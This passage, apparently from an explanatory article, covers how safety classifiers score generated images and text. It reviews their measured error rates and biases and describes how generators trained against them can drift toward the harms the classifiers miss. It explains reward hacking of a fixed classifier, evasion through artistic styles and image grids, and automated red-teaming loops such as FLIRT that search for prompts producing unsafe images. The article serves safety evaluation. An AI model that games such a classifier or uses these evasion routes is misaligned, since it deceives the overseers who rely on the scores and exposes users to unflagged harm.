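# Using external safety classifiers as feedback to diagnose and repair generative models

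## What a safety classifier measures and how its output reaches developers

A safety classifier is a model that scores an image or a text for harmful content, such as nudity, violence or abuse. It is separate from the generative model whose outputs it scores, and it often comes from another organisation. Online platforms use such classifiers to moderate what people upload. Developers of generative models also use the scores to clean a model's training data, find the prompts on which it fails, choose among its outputs, or reward it during training. Classifiers make mistakes, so a lower score after a repair may mean that the model produces less harmful content or that it produces harmful content the classifier misses.

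The generators discussed here are text-to-image diffusion models and language models. A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into a picture. During training, developers add random noise to captioned images and adjust a neural network until it can predict the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise. Over tens of steps, it uses the prompt to estimate the remaining noise and subtracts part of it each time. A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws a token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

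Neither process includes a test for harm. Both models reproduce the patterns in their training data, including harmful ones, and both involve chance, so the same prompt can produce a harmless picture on one run and a violent one on the next. A model's harmfulness is therefore the share of its outputs, over some set of prompts, that are harmful. To measure that share, a person or a classifier has to judge many outputs.

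### From output to score to verdict

Image classifiers commonly convert a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and then score the embedding. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* ("not safe for work"), which screens image datasets, takes embeddings computed by OpenAI's CLIP model and uses a small neural network to convert each one into a single score between 0 (safe) and 1 (explicit or unsafe). Hive's *CSAM Detection*, a commercial tool for finding child sexual abuse material, works in much the same way but returns a score for each class, and the scores add up to 1. For text, developers often use a guard model, which is a safety classifier built from a language model to judge prompts and answers.

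Most classifiers learn their definition of harm from training examples. Their scores reflect how strongly an output resembles what their makers labelled as harmful, so a score of 0.8 does not mean twice as much harm as 0.4. OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy together with the content to judge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that a team can therefore change the policy without retraining the model.

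Developers choose a threshold and flag every output that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful outputs but also flags more harmless ones. NVIDIA advises users to review a sample of scores before choosing a threshold.

A missed harm is a harmful output that the classifier passes, and a false alarm is a harmless output that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. Research papers often use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead, whose meanings depend on what the paper counts as positive. For example, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) count a correct answer as positive in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, whereas a paper on moderation would usually count a harmful output as positive.

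Precision is fairly easy to check because reviewers only need to look at what the classifier flagged. Recall is much harder to check, since someone has to find the harmful outputs among those that passed, and most outputs usually pass.

### Why developers use classifiers at all

A safety classifier stands in for human judgement because asking people to assess every output would be too expensive and slow. Lee and colleagues describe automated judges as a cheap and scalable alternative to human evaluation. A training run may require assessments of many thousands of outputs, and a filter in a consumer product has to return a result before the user loses patience. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, in combination with human review.

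Classifiers also spare reviewers some of the worst material. Google's Content Safety API, which OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends, ranks images and videos by priority so that people can start with the most likely cases of abuse. Developers have a further reason to use an external classifier for child sexual abuse material, because they cannot simply collect and label such images to train their own. OpenAI uses Safer, a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn. Hive, which also works with Thorn, deletes the original media as soon as it computes the embeddings.

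### Four routes back to the generator

Filtering the training data puts the least pressure on the generator to satisfy the classifier. The classifier scores every image or text before training starts, developers delete whatever scores above the threshold, and the generator learns from the rest. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports using safety classifiers this way against explicit material. The classifier's only feedback is whether to keep or drop each training example. Since it never scores the generator's own outputs, the procedure doesn't steer the generator towards the classifier's errors. But the generator still learns from harmful examples that the classifier misses, and false alarms remove harmless material from the training data.

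Developers can also use the classifier to diagnose the generator. They run a large set of prompts, score the outputs and look for a failure mode, meaning a describable kind of input on which the generator tends to produce harmful output. OpenAI, for example, reports results by category for prompts that it wrote to elicit forbidden images from one of its two new models. The political prompts led to a safe image in 90.4% of cases, but the sexual ones did so in only 10.4%. Developers receive a list of weak points, and the generator does not change until they choose a repair. How much it changes then depends on that repair. The main risk at this stage is omission, because a kind of harm that the classifier misses never gets onto the list. OpenAI cautions that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to a fixed set of prompts.

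Selection uses the classifier's score after training to decide what the user receives, without changing the generator's parameters. A filter blocks every flagged output, or the generator produces several candidates and a program returns the one with the lowest harm score. If a filter only blocks flagged outputs, the harmful outputs that the classifier misses reach users as often as they did without it. Choosing among more candidates selects more strongly for a low score, which an output can get either because it is harmless or because the classifier scored it incorrectly.

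Reward in training pushes hardest. The generator produces outputs, the classifier scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the generator's parameters so that well-scored outputs become more probable. Then the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective, which in plain notation is:

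maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(model in training ‖ original model)

Here x is a prompt, y is an output, and r is the reward, which could be 1 minus the classifier's harm score. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. With a small β, training can move the model far from the original to increase the reward. Each update makes outputs that pass the classifier more likely, and a harmful output that passes by mistake earns the same reward as a harmless one.

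### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is often shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A classifier's verdict is one such measure, a proxy score that stands in for the real harmlessness developers want. Developers train on proxies because, as Wang and colleagues explain, true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe. A fixed classifier is especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law because its errors stay the same throughout training, which gives the generator time to move towards them.

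*Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, describes four ways that optimising a proxy can fail to achieve the goal, and each can apply to safety classifiers. In regressional failure, the outputs with the lowest harm scores got them partly through classifier error, so the best of them is somewhat more harmful than its score suggests. In extremal failure, strong optimisation can produce outputs unlike anything in the classifier's training data, where its scores may mean little. In causal failure, the score may depend on a feature that merely accompanies harm, so the generator can drop the feature and keep the harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a similar case, in which a reward model favours long answers because length correlates with quality. In adversarial failure, a capable enough generator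 might manipulate the classifier, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton judged the models in their experiments incapable of this.

Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps improving while the real goal stalls or gets worse. How much damage this does depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a very simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus some error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is weak, meaning that optimisation past a certain point is useless but not harmful. If the errors have a thicker tail than the goal, so that extreme errors are more likely than equally extreme values of the goal, the law is strong, meaning that among the top values of the measure, a higher measure goes with a lower goal. In this model, a classifier that is slightly wrong everywhere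 is a safer target than one that is usually right but occasionally wildly wrong.

### Working back from flags to harm

If developers know a classifier's error rates, they can correct for them. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and supplied the adjustment. For a safety classifier it runs as follows. Flags come from harmful outputs that the classifier catches and from harmless outputs that set off a false alarm:

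flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this form of the formula for a language model's failure rate. It assumes that the classifier does better than chance, meaning that its recall exceeds its false-alarm rate.

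The same drop in a classifier's flagged rate can correspond to very different reductions in harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a classifier with a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 5% of a generator's outputs. The true rate of harm is then about 10.3%. Developers repair the generator, and the flagged rate drops by 70%, to 1.5%. If recall and the false-alarm rate are unchanged, the true rate is now about 1.3%, and the repair has removed seven-eighths of the harm. But if the repair has shifted the generator towards harms that the classifier mostly misses, recall might fall to 10%. With the same false-alarm rate, the true rate would then be about 5.6%, and the repair would have removed a little under half of the harm.

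| Per 10,000 outputs (invented numbers, rounded) | Before the repair | After, recall still 40% | After, recall now 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 150 | 150 |
| Truly harmful | 1,026 | 128 | 556 |
| Harmful and flagged | 410 | 51 | 56 |
| Missed harms | 615 | 77 | 500 |

The flagged rate cannot distinguish the last two columns. Reviewing the flagged outputs would not help much either, since precision is 34% in one case and 37% in the other. Reviewing the outputs that passed would reveal the difference, because a random sample of 400 should contain about 3 harmful outputs in the good case and about 20 in the bad one.

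A classifier's recall can differ between two modes of the same generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares two modes of an image generator on the same hostile prompts. The standard mode produced violating images 22.0% of the time, and the image classifier's recall was 87.3%. The "thinking" mode, which OpenAI trained to turn such requests into safe ones, produced violating images 6.7% of the time, and recall was 76.9%. A second classifier screens the prompts. The card's counts imply that violating images missed by both classifiers made up 0.87% of all outputs in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode, so nearly all the violating images that thinking mode eliminated were ones the classifiers would have caught anyway. Thinking mode may have mostly eliminated violations that were easy to detect, which would lower recall without any overoptimisation. Nothing in the card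 suggests that OpenAI trained this mode against the classifiers. An automated grader decided which images were violations, so all these figures exclude any violations it missed.

Developers can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them after a repair only if its errors depend solely on whether an answer is truly right or wrong. Lee and colleagues show that the correction then stays unbiased on new data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when this condition fails in a comparison of two models. The judges in its case study graded exam answers for correctness rather than harm, but the algebra is the same. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge and one shared set of error rates, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a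 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was far worse at grading Gemma's answers, and the denominator of the correction formula was about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

A generator before and after a repair counts as two models in this sense, so developers need human labels on outputs from each. They may need many labels, because a small denominator magnifies every error. In the invented example with 10% recall, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% instead of 1% would lower the estimate from 5.6% to 3.4%. When Fiedler gave each model its own error rates in the same formula, the biology interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* notes that a corrected rate below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed error rates, but those rates can also be wrong when the result looks plausible. Lee and colleagues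 find that even for a fairly good judge, one that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, it can take about 200 labelled examples to get an interval narrower than ten points, which is about the rate of harm in the invented example before its repair.

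## How accurate the common image safety classifiers are

Published error rates for image safety classifiers vary widely, partly because the tests use different pictures and the classifiers cover different harms. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared five classifiers that researchers and developers used heavily at the time, four of which are small additions to CLIP.

### How the classifiers work

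OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text. CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, which produce embeddings of the same length. Training moved each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The embedding of a dog photo therefore ends up close to that of the words "a photo of a dog", and a program can compare any image with any phrase. Programs usually compare them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

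Q16 compares a picture with two text embeddings, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones, and chooses the closer. The embeddings started as encodings of ordinary sentences such as "This image is positive". Prompt learning then adjusted their numbers to fit 2,941 labelled pictures from the Socio-Moral Image Database, which covers harm, inequality, degradation and deception. The adjusted embeddings need not match any real sentence. Q16 covers violence and several other harms, but not sexual content.

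The safety checker in Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, needs no training of its own. It measures how close a generated picture is to each concept in a fixed list, such as "nude" or "sex", and withholds the picture if any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold. Qu and colleagues count 20 concepts, while Leu, Nakashima and Garcia count 17 in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (2024). The counts probably differ because the public code stores 17 concepts that can block a picture and three "special care" concepts. Similarity to one of those three doesn't block a picture by itself, but it makes the other 17 thresholds stricter.

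LAION, the organisation behind the web-scraped image collections LAION-400M and LAION-5B, trained its NSFW Detector on about 242,000 pictures. The detector has the same basic design as NVIDIA's classifier. MultiHeaded adds five scoring layers to CLIP, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Its makers trained it on only 800 pictures, all AI-generated.

NudeNet, which doesn't use CLIP, includes one model that locates exposed body parts and another that classifies the whole picture. Papers often call either one "NudeNet". Qu and colleagues tested the whole-picture model, which was trained on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images. The body-part model gives each part a confidence score, and researchers choose their own thresholds. *SafeRoPE* (2026) counts a picture as unsafe if any explicit part scores above 0.65, while *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering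 for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses 0.6. NudeNet rates from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same model and threshold.

### UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues took their 11 categories of harm from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E. They used 158 keywords to search LAION-5B for real-world pictures and the Lexica gallery for AI-generated ones, made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Two authors labelled each of the 12,932 results, and a third joined them where they disagreed. Discarding unclear pictures left 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe. Agreement between the labellers was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so some of the classifiers' apparent errors are probably disagreements about the correct label.

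Besides the five conventional classifiers, they tested three vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. These were LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Each model judged every picture under three different prompts, and the majority verdict counted. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

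The table gives the scores for the three classifiers with the most informative coverage. A dash marks a category outside a classifier's scope.

| F1, real-world / AI-generated | Q16 | MultiHeaded | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.641 / 0.336 | 0.320 / 0.225 | 0.556 / 0.254 |
| Harassment | 0.517 / 0.416 | – | 0.706 / 0.635 |
| Violence | 0.693 / 0.612 | 0.247 / 0.533 | 0.774 / 0.712 |
| Self-harm | 0.421 / 0.521 | – | 0.557 / 0.613 |
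| Sexual | – | 0.692 / 0.815 | 0.866 / 0.827 |
| Shocking | 0.630 / 0.836 | 0.644 / 0.780 | 0.724 / 0.875 |
| Illegal activity | 0.681 / 0.497 | – | 0.897 / 0.701 |
| Deception | 0.762 / 0.384 | – | 0.827 / 0.422 |
| Political | 0.271 / 0.597 | 0.209 / 0.744 | 0.605 / 0.909 |
| Health | 0.144 / 0.615 | – | 0.405 / 0.621 |
| Spam | – | – | 0.718 / 0.171 |

GPT-4V had the best overall score, 0.709, against 0.559 for InstructBLIP and 0.549 for LLaVA. But it cost about $20 and took about 50 minutes per thousand pictures, and its score fell to 0.61 under the simplest of the three prompts. Many researchers instead flagged a picture if either Q16 or NudeNet did, and this combination scored 0.665 on the categories it covers.

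F1 gives no credit for harmless pictures that a classifier passes, so it can be misleadingly high for a classifier that flags too much. About 40% of the pictures in UnsafeBench are unsafe, so flagging every picture would give an F1 of 0.57, higher than LLaVA or InstructBLIP achieved. The problem is worse in the sexual category, where *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) counts 683 unsafe pictures out of 1,054, so flagging everything would score 0.786. Of the seven classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested on this category, only GPT-4V did better, at 0.847. The Stable Diffusion checker scored 0.785, LAION's NSFW Detector 0.738 and NudeNet 0.624.

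The share of unsafe pictures also complicates the comparison between real and AI-generated images. All five classifiers that cover hate scored lower on the AI-generated pictures, and all five that cover political images scored higher. The simplest explanation is that unsafe pictures were rarer among the AI-generated images in the hate category and more common among those in the political category. The sexual category offers better evidence that AI-generated pictures are harder for some classifiers. The Stable Diffusion checker fell from 0.833 on real pictures to 0.727 on AI-generated ones, LAION's NSFW Detector from 0.783 to 0.678, and NudeNet from 0.650 to 0.596. The LAION detector and NudeNet were trained on real-world pictures. MultiHeaded, which was trained on AI-generated pictures, scored higher on them than on real ones.

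Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the AI-generated pictures the classifiers missed showed nudity or violence in an artistic style, or were grids of several smaller pictures. To test this, they took unsafe photographs that the classifiers had caught, used Stable Diffusion to give them an increasingly strong oil-painting style, and rebuilt them as grids. NudeNet, LAION's NSFW Detector and Q16 generally caught fewer of them as the style grew stronger or the grid finer. The test was small, with 17 originals and 153 variants, but it changed the style while keeping the unsafe content.

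Even the better classifiers made many errors in the hateful category. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful pictures and flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but flagged 42.5% of the harmless ones. Fifty-eight hateful pictures got past both classifiers, including some with neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

On average, the conventional classifiers kept 29% to 51% of their correct classifications when images were altered by random noise or one of three kinds of deliberate attack, with changes too small to see easily.

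### False alarms by gender, skin tone and age

Leu and colleagues examined false alarms on ordinary photographs of people from two standard research datasets, Google Conceptual Captions and MSCOCO. They tested LAION's NSFW Detector, the Stable Diffusion checker and NSFW-CNN, an older image classifier that does not use CLIP. They treated every photograph as safe, so the audit cannot measure recall.

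The table shows the percentage of harmless pictures in the Google collection that each classifier flagged. Gender, skin tone and age are as the labellers perceived them.

| False-alarm rate (%) | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Age 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's NSFW Detector | 18.5 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
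| NSFW-CNN | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In the Google collection, LAION's NSFW Detector flagged pictures of women about 28 times as often as pictures of men. On MSCOCO the gap was smaller but still large, at 5.1% for women and 0.8% for men, while the Stable Diffusion checker flagged the two at almost equal rates. Leu and colleagues suspect that the Google collection contains more borderline pictures because its selection rules are looser. LAION's detector flagged only one of 11,685 pictures in a control collection without people, so a test on landscapes and objects would have made it look almost perfect.

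The skin-tone result is less certain because lighter-skinned people appeared in about eight times as many pictures as darker-skinned people. The age groups are small too, with 223 pictures of older people and 745 of children. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about whether LAION's NSFW Detector or the Stable Diffusion checker flagged children most. Many of the pictures of children that were wrongly flagged showed babies in nappies or without clothes.

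To find out what triggered the flags, Leu and colleagues masked parts of each picture and measured how the score changed. With LAION's NSFW Detector, the region that most affected the score was usually a woman's face, in one case despite a man with far more bare skin beside her. The Stable Diffusion checker also reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

If developers reward a generator for low scores from such a classifier, these false alarms change whom the generator depicts. Suppose half of its pictures for "a person eating lunch" show women, and each picture gets a reward of 1 if LAION's NSFW Detector passes it and 0 otherwise. With the rates in the table, and a KL penalty so small that only passing pictures remain, the share of women would fall from 50% to about 45%. The share could fall much further if developers rewarded lower raw scores directly. A picture of a man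 that scores 0.02 would then get a higher reward than a picture of a woman that scores 0.05, even though both pass, and training could continue until women hardly appeared.

The other biases would affect the generator in the same way. When a prompt doesn't specify appearance, the generator would produce fewer lighter-skinned people. Feedback from LAION's NSFW Detector would also make it produce fewer people in their teens and twenties, and feedback from the Stable Diffusion checker would make it produce fewer children. When a prompt specifies a woman, the generator might lower the classifier's score by hiding or shrinking her face, without reducing nudity. A data filter with the same errors reduces these groups' share of the data before training, as happened with women in DALL·E 2's training data.

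### Artistic nudity

Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three classifiers on art: NudeNet, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2 and the dating app Bumble's Private Detector. They collected 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. They counted all the art as safe.

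| Share flagged | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector raised the fewest false alarms on art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it was simply more permissive. The three classifiers often disagreed about individual works. They unanimously flagged only 5 of the 143 censored pieces and unanimously passed 55.

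On the WikiArt nudes, NudeNet flagged 8.3% of works showing women and 5.5% of those showing men, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 showed no such gap overall, but it wrongly flagged older art much more often. Its false-alarm rate for female nudes was 50.8% for works from before 1800 and 20.6% for those from 2000 onwards.

A generator trained on OpenNSFW2's scores would therefore tend to lose classical nudes along with pornography, and the other two classifiers would push it away from female nudes more than male ones. NudeNet flagged nearly all the pornographic photographs but passed 92% of the WikiArt nudes, so a generator could learn to improve its score by showing naked people in paintings instead of clothing them. The oil-painting test in UnsafeBench suggests the same could happen with sexual and violent pictures. Developers would have to decide whether this change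 counts as a repair. Riccio and colleagues treat artistic nudity as harmless, whereas Qu and colleagues label a picture by its content, whatever its style.

### Newer classifiers

These 2024 studies tested models that developers have since replaced or supplemented with guard models that read images. In 2026, Panchal and colleagues tested some of these newer models on UnsafeBench's sexual category. The researchers work for the company that makes KidsNanny, one of the systems they compared, and nobody has independently verified their results. The last column is calculated from their precision and recall figures.

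| Classifier | Recall | Precision | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 78% | 74% | 51% |
| Falconsai | 41% | 91% | 7% |
| Freepik | 76% | 87% | 21% |
| LlavaGuard | 83% | 86% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 94% | 65% | about 90% |
| KidsNanny | 89% | 83% | 33% |

ShieldGemma 2, Google's guard model for images, had the highest recall, but it flagged harmless pictures nearly as often as harmful ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information in this test. The harmless pictures were unusually difficult because they came from searches for sexual keywords. On pictures without people, all the classifiers had false-alarm rates of around 1%. A developer who wants to correct a flagged rate for classifier error has to know whether the generator's output is closer to the difficult pictures or to the pictures without people. With NudeNet's rates from the table, the denominator of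 the correction formula would be only 0.27.

A classifier's measured accuracy depends as much on the test setup as on the model. Panchal and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.767 for ShieldGemma 2, while its makers had reported 0.642 on the same category. Panchal and colleagues' score for NudeNet, 0.760, was also far above the 0.624 that Qu and colleagues had found.

Guard models have done no better across all 11 categories. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six from other groups on UnsafeBench's held-out portion. Flagging every image would give an F1 of about 0.57, and only one of the six, SafeGuard-VL-RL, exceeded that, with 0.624. ShieldGemma 2 scored 0.473 and Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 0.071. The paper's own model reached 0.641, still below GPT-4V's 0.709 from two years earlier, though the prompts and the exact set of images differed.

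Developers report much better results on their own test sets. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its guard model was 92.0% accurate on one collection and 91.3% on another, well ahead of GPT-4o on both. The researchers kept a harmful picture in the first collection only if four vision-language models all agreed on its category. That removes labelling errors, but also many of the ambiguous pictures on which classifiers fail. They labelled the second collection by hand, which makes its result more convincing.

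Classifiers make more errors on images designed to be difficult. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) found that classifiers misjudged between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content in a synthetic set, depending on the classifier.

Agreement between two classifiers is limited evidence that they are accurate. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.943 between Q16's and GPT-4o's safety scores for violence, but those scores describe whole models and settings, not single images. Two classifiers can rank generators in nearly the same order and still miss the same harmful images, as Q16 and GPT-4V did with the 58 hateful ones.

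Song and colleagues also tested how well models follow written policies like those gpt-oss-safeguard takes. They showed each model the same picture under one set of rules that allowed it and another that prohibited it. For instance, a medical policy might permit nudity in a clinical setting, while a family policy would block it. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered correctly under both sets of rules. On average, Llama Guard 4 got 1.6% of the pairs right, GPT-5.4 got 45.5% and Gemini 3 Flash got 50.6%. The model that Song and colleagues trained on such pairs got 72.1%.

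Classifiers have the most trouble with pictures whose harm lies in their use. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, collected AI-generated images such as forged records, fake interfaces and a cheerful cartoon poster with dangerous advice about medicines. None of these needs to show anything violent or sexual. On 500 such images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful, five dedicated guard models had the following recall when they saw only the picture:

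| Guard model | Recall |
|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% |

Llama Guard 4's score rose to 43.0% when it was also given the prompt. The models wrongly flagged no more than 5.5% of 200 harmless images of the same types, so they were passing nearly everything rather than flagging images at random. LlavaGuard had caught 83% of the unsafe pictures in Panchal and colleagues' test of sexual content.

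GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 62.6% of the harmful images when asked a single question based on a general safety policy. Zhu and colleagues then had it check separately whether the image contained relevant content, whether that content could do substantial harm, and whether the image's design contributed to that harm. Recall rose to 90.8%, with no false alarms on the 200 harmless images. Zhu and colleagues designed both the benchmark and this procedure, so the result needs confirmation on images from other sources.

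## Finding the failures of text-to-image models with classifiers as judges

A classifier with mediocre recall can still help developers find where an image generator fails, because they need convincing examples of each failure mode, not every harmful image. The classifier's errors matter more when it misses a whole kind of harm, or when developers use the share of images it flags to compare two versions of a generator.

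### The diagnostic loop

Developers start by collecting prompts, which they can write themselves, invite the public to write, generate with a language model, or take from real user requests. The source of the prompts determines what the results mean. For example, even if 30% of the images from hostile prompts are harmful, ordinary users may see harmful images far less often.

The next step is to generate several images for each prompt, because the results vary by chance. If a prompt produces a harmful image one time in five, a single image will look safe 80% of the time. With twelve images, the chance of seeing at least one harmful image is 93%.

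The classifier then scores every image. Developers who store the scores as well as the verdicts can try another threshold later without regenerating the images.

Flagged images are easier to interpret when grouped by theme. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) computed embeddings for about 1,500 images and used them to cluster the images into 20 groups. It also looked for words that appeared with a particular type of harm more often than chance. For example, words for beaches and the sea tended to appear with nude images.

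People then check random samples of both the flagged images and those that passed. Even if they find nothing harmful in a sample of 300 images that passed, about 1% of all the images that passed could still be harmful.

Developers can now describe the failure mode, for instance as "beach scenes that contain nudity". A good description lets someone else write new prompts of the same kind. If those prompts rarely produce harmful images, the description has probably missed the real cause.

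After a repair, developers rerun the original prompts with the same number of images, the same classifier and the same threshold. They also need new prompts that fit the description, because the repair may have worked only for the old wording, and new human labels, because the classifier's error rates may have changed.

### FLIRT: letting the scores choose the next prompts

A fixed list of prompts can only reveal failures that somebody thought to test. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), short for Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming, introduced a loop that uses the classifiers' scores to choose which prompts to try next. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. "In-context" refers to a language model's ability to imitate examples in its input without any change to its parameters.

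The loop starts with a handful of prompts written by people. A small language model, GPT-Neo, reads them and writes a new one in the same vein. The image generator turns the new prompt into a picture, which Q16 and NudeNet then score. If either classifier flags the picture, the prompt becomes a candidate for the list of examples. In the version that Mehrabi and colleagues call "scoring", the program keeps the list with the highest value of:

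list score = λ₁ × sum of (NudeNet score + Q16 score) + λ₂ × sum of (1 − similarity)

The first sum runs over the prompts in the list and uses the picture each one produced. The second runs over all pairs of prompts and rewards variety. In the main experiment λ₂ was zero, so a new prompt replaced the lowest-scoring example whenever it scored higher. The language model then imitated the updated list, and the cycle repeated 1,000 times for each of three sets of starting prompts.

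Mehrabi and colleagues ran the loop against Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four versions of it with increasingly strong safety mechanisms. They compared scoring with a variant, Scoring-LIFO, which normally replaces only the most recently added example. Their baseline was an earlier method that generates 1,000 prompts, selects examples from them by score, and uses those examples to generate 1,000 more. The table shows the percentage of images that at least one classifier flagged, followed by the percentage of prompts that were unique.

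| Flagged / unique (%) | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 85.2 / 57.1 | 69.7 / 97.3 | 33.6 / 97.8 |
| Medium safety | 90.8 / 30.8 | 56.3 / 95.1 | 23.9 / 98.7 |
| Strong safety | 84.6 / 38.1 | 41.8 / 91.9 | 18.6 / 99.1 |
| Maximum safety | 41.0 / 88.8 | 34.6 / 96.8 | 14.1 / 98.0 |

Scoring had the highest flagged rates, partly because the language model kept repeating prompts that worked. On standard Stable Diffusion, scoring produced about 571 different prompts per 1,000, including the unsuccessful ones. Scoring-LIFO got about 697 images flagged with at most 27 repeats, so at least 670 different prompts worked. Scoring-LIFO was therefore the better method for a developer who wants a list of weaknesses, despite its lower flagged rate. Scoring repeated prompts even more with another language model, BLOOM. On one version of the generator, it reached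 a flagged rate of 86.6% with only 3.9% unique prompts. Raising λ₂ made the prompts more varied but lowered the flagged rate.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested whether classifier errors might affect their findings by repeating the experiment with some of the verdicts flipped at random. With 20% flipped, the scoring method still reached 77.6%, against 40.5% for the baseline. This is reassuring about random errors, but real classifiers tend to make the same mistake on similar pictures. If Q16 consistently flags some harmless kind of picture, prompts for it will keep scoring well and the language model will write more of them. Searching for high scores can thus accumulate false alarms, just as training for low scores can accumulate missed harms. A classifier may therefore be much less precise on the loop's output than on an ordinary test set.

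Harmful images that the classifiers miss also distort the search. If neither classifier flags an image, its prompt isn't added to the list, so the language model can't imitate it. The loop would probably explore nudity and gore thoroughly but neglect the political images that Q16 classifies poorly.

The experiments also suggest that a retest should include both the old prompts and a new search. Of the prompts that had worked on standard Stable Diffusion, 72.1% also worked on the strong-safety version. When the loop searched that version afresh, 84.6% of its images were flagged, so testing only the old prompts would have made the safety mechanism look somewhat better than it was. On the maximum-safety version, 54.7% of the old prompts worked, but only 41.0% of the images from a new search were flagged. The comparison is rough because the test of old prompts used only one of the three starting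 sets.

Turning on Stable Diffusion's own safety checker made little difference to the standard model's results, with 86.3% of images still flagged. The checker looks for sexual content, so the loop may have concentrated on violent or shocking images, which Q16 covers.

### Adversarial Nibbler: prompts and labels from people

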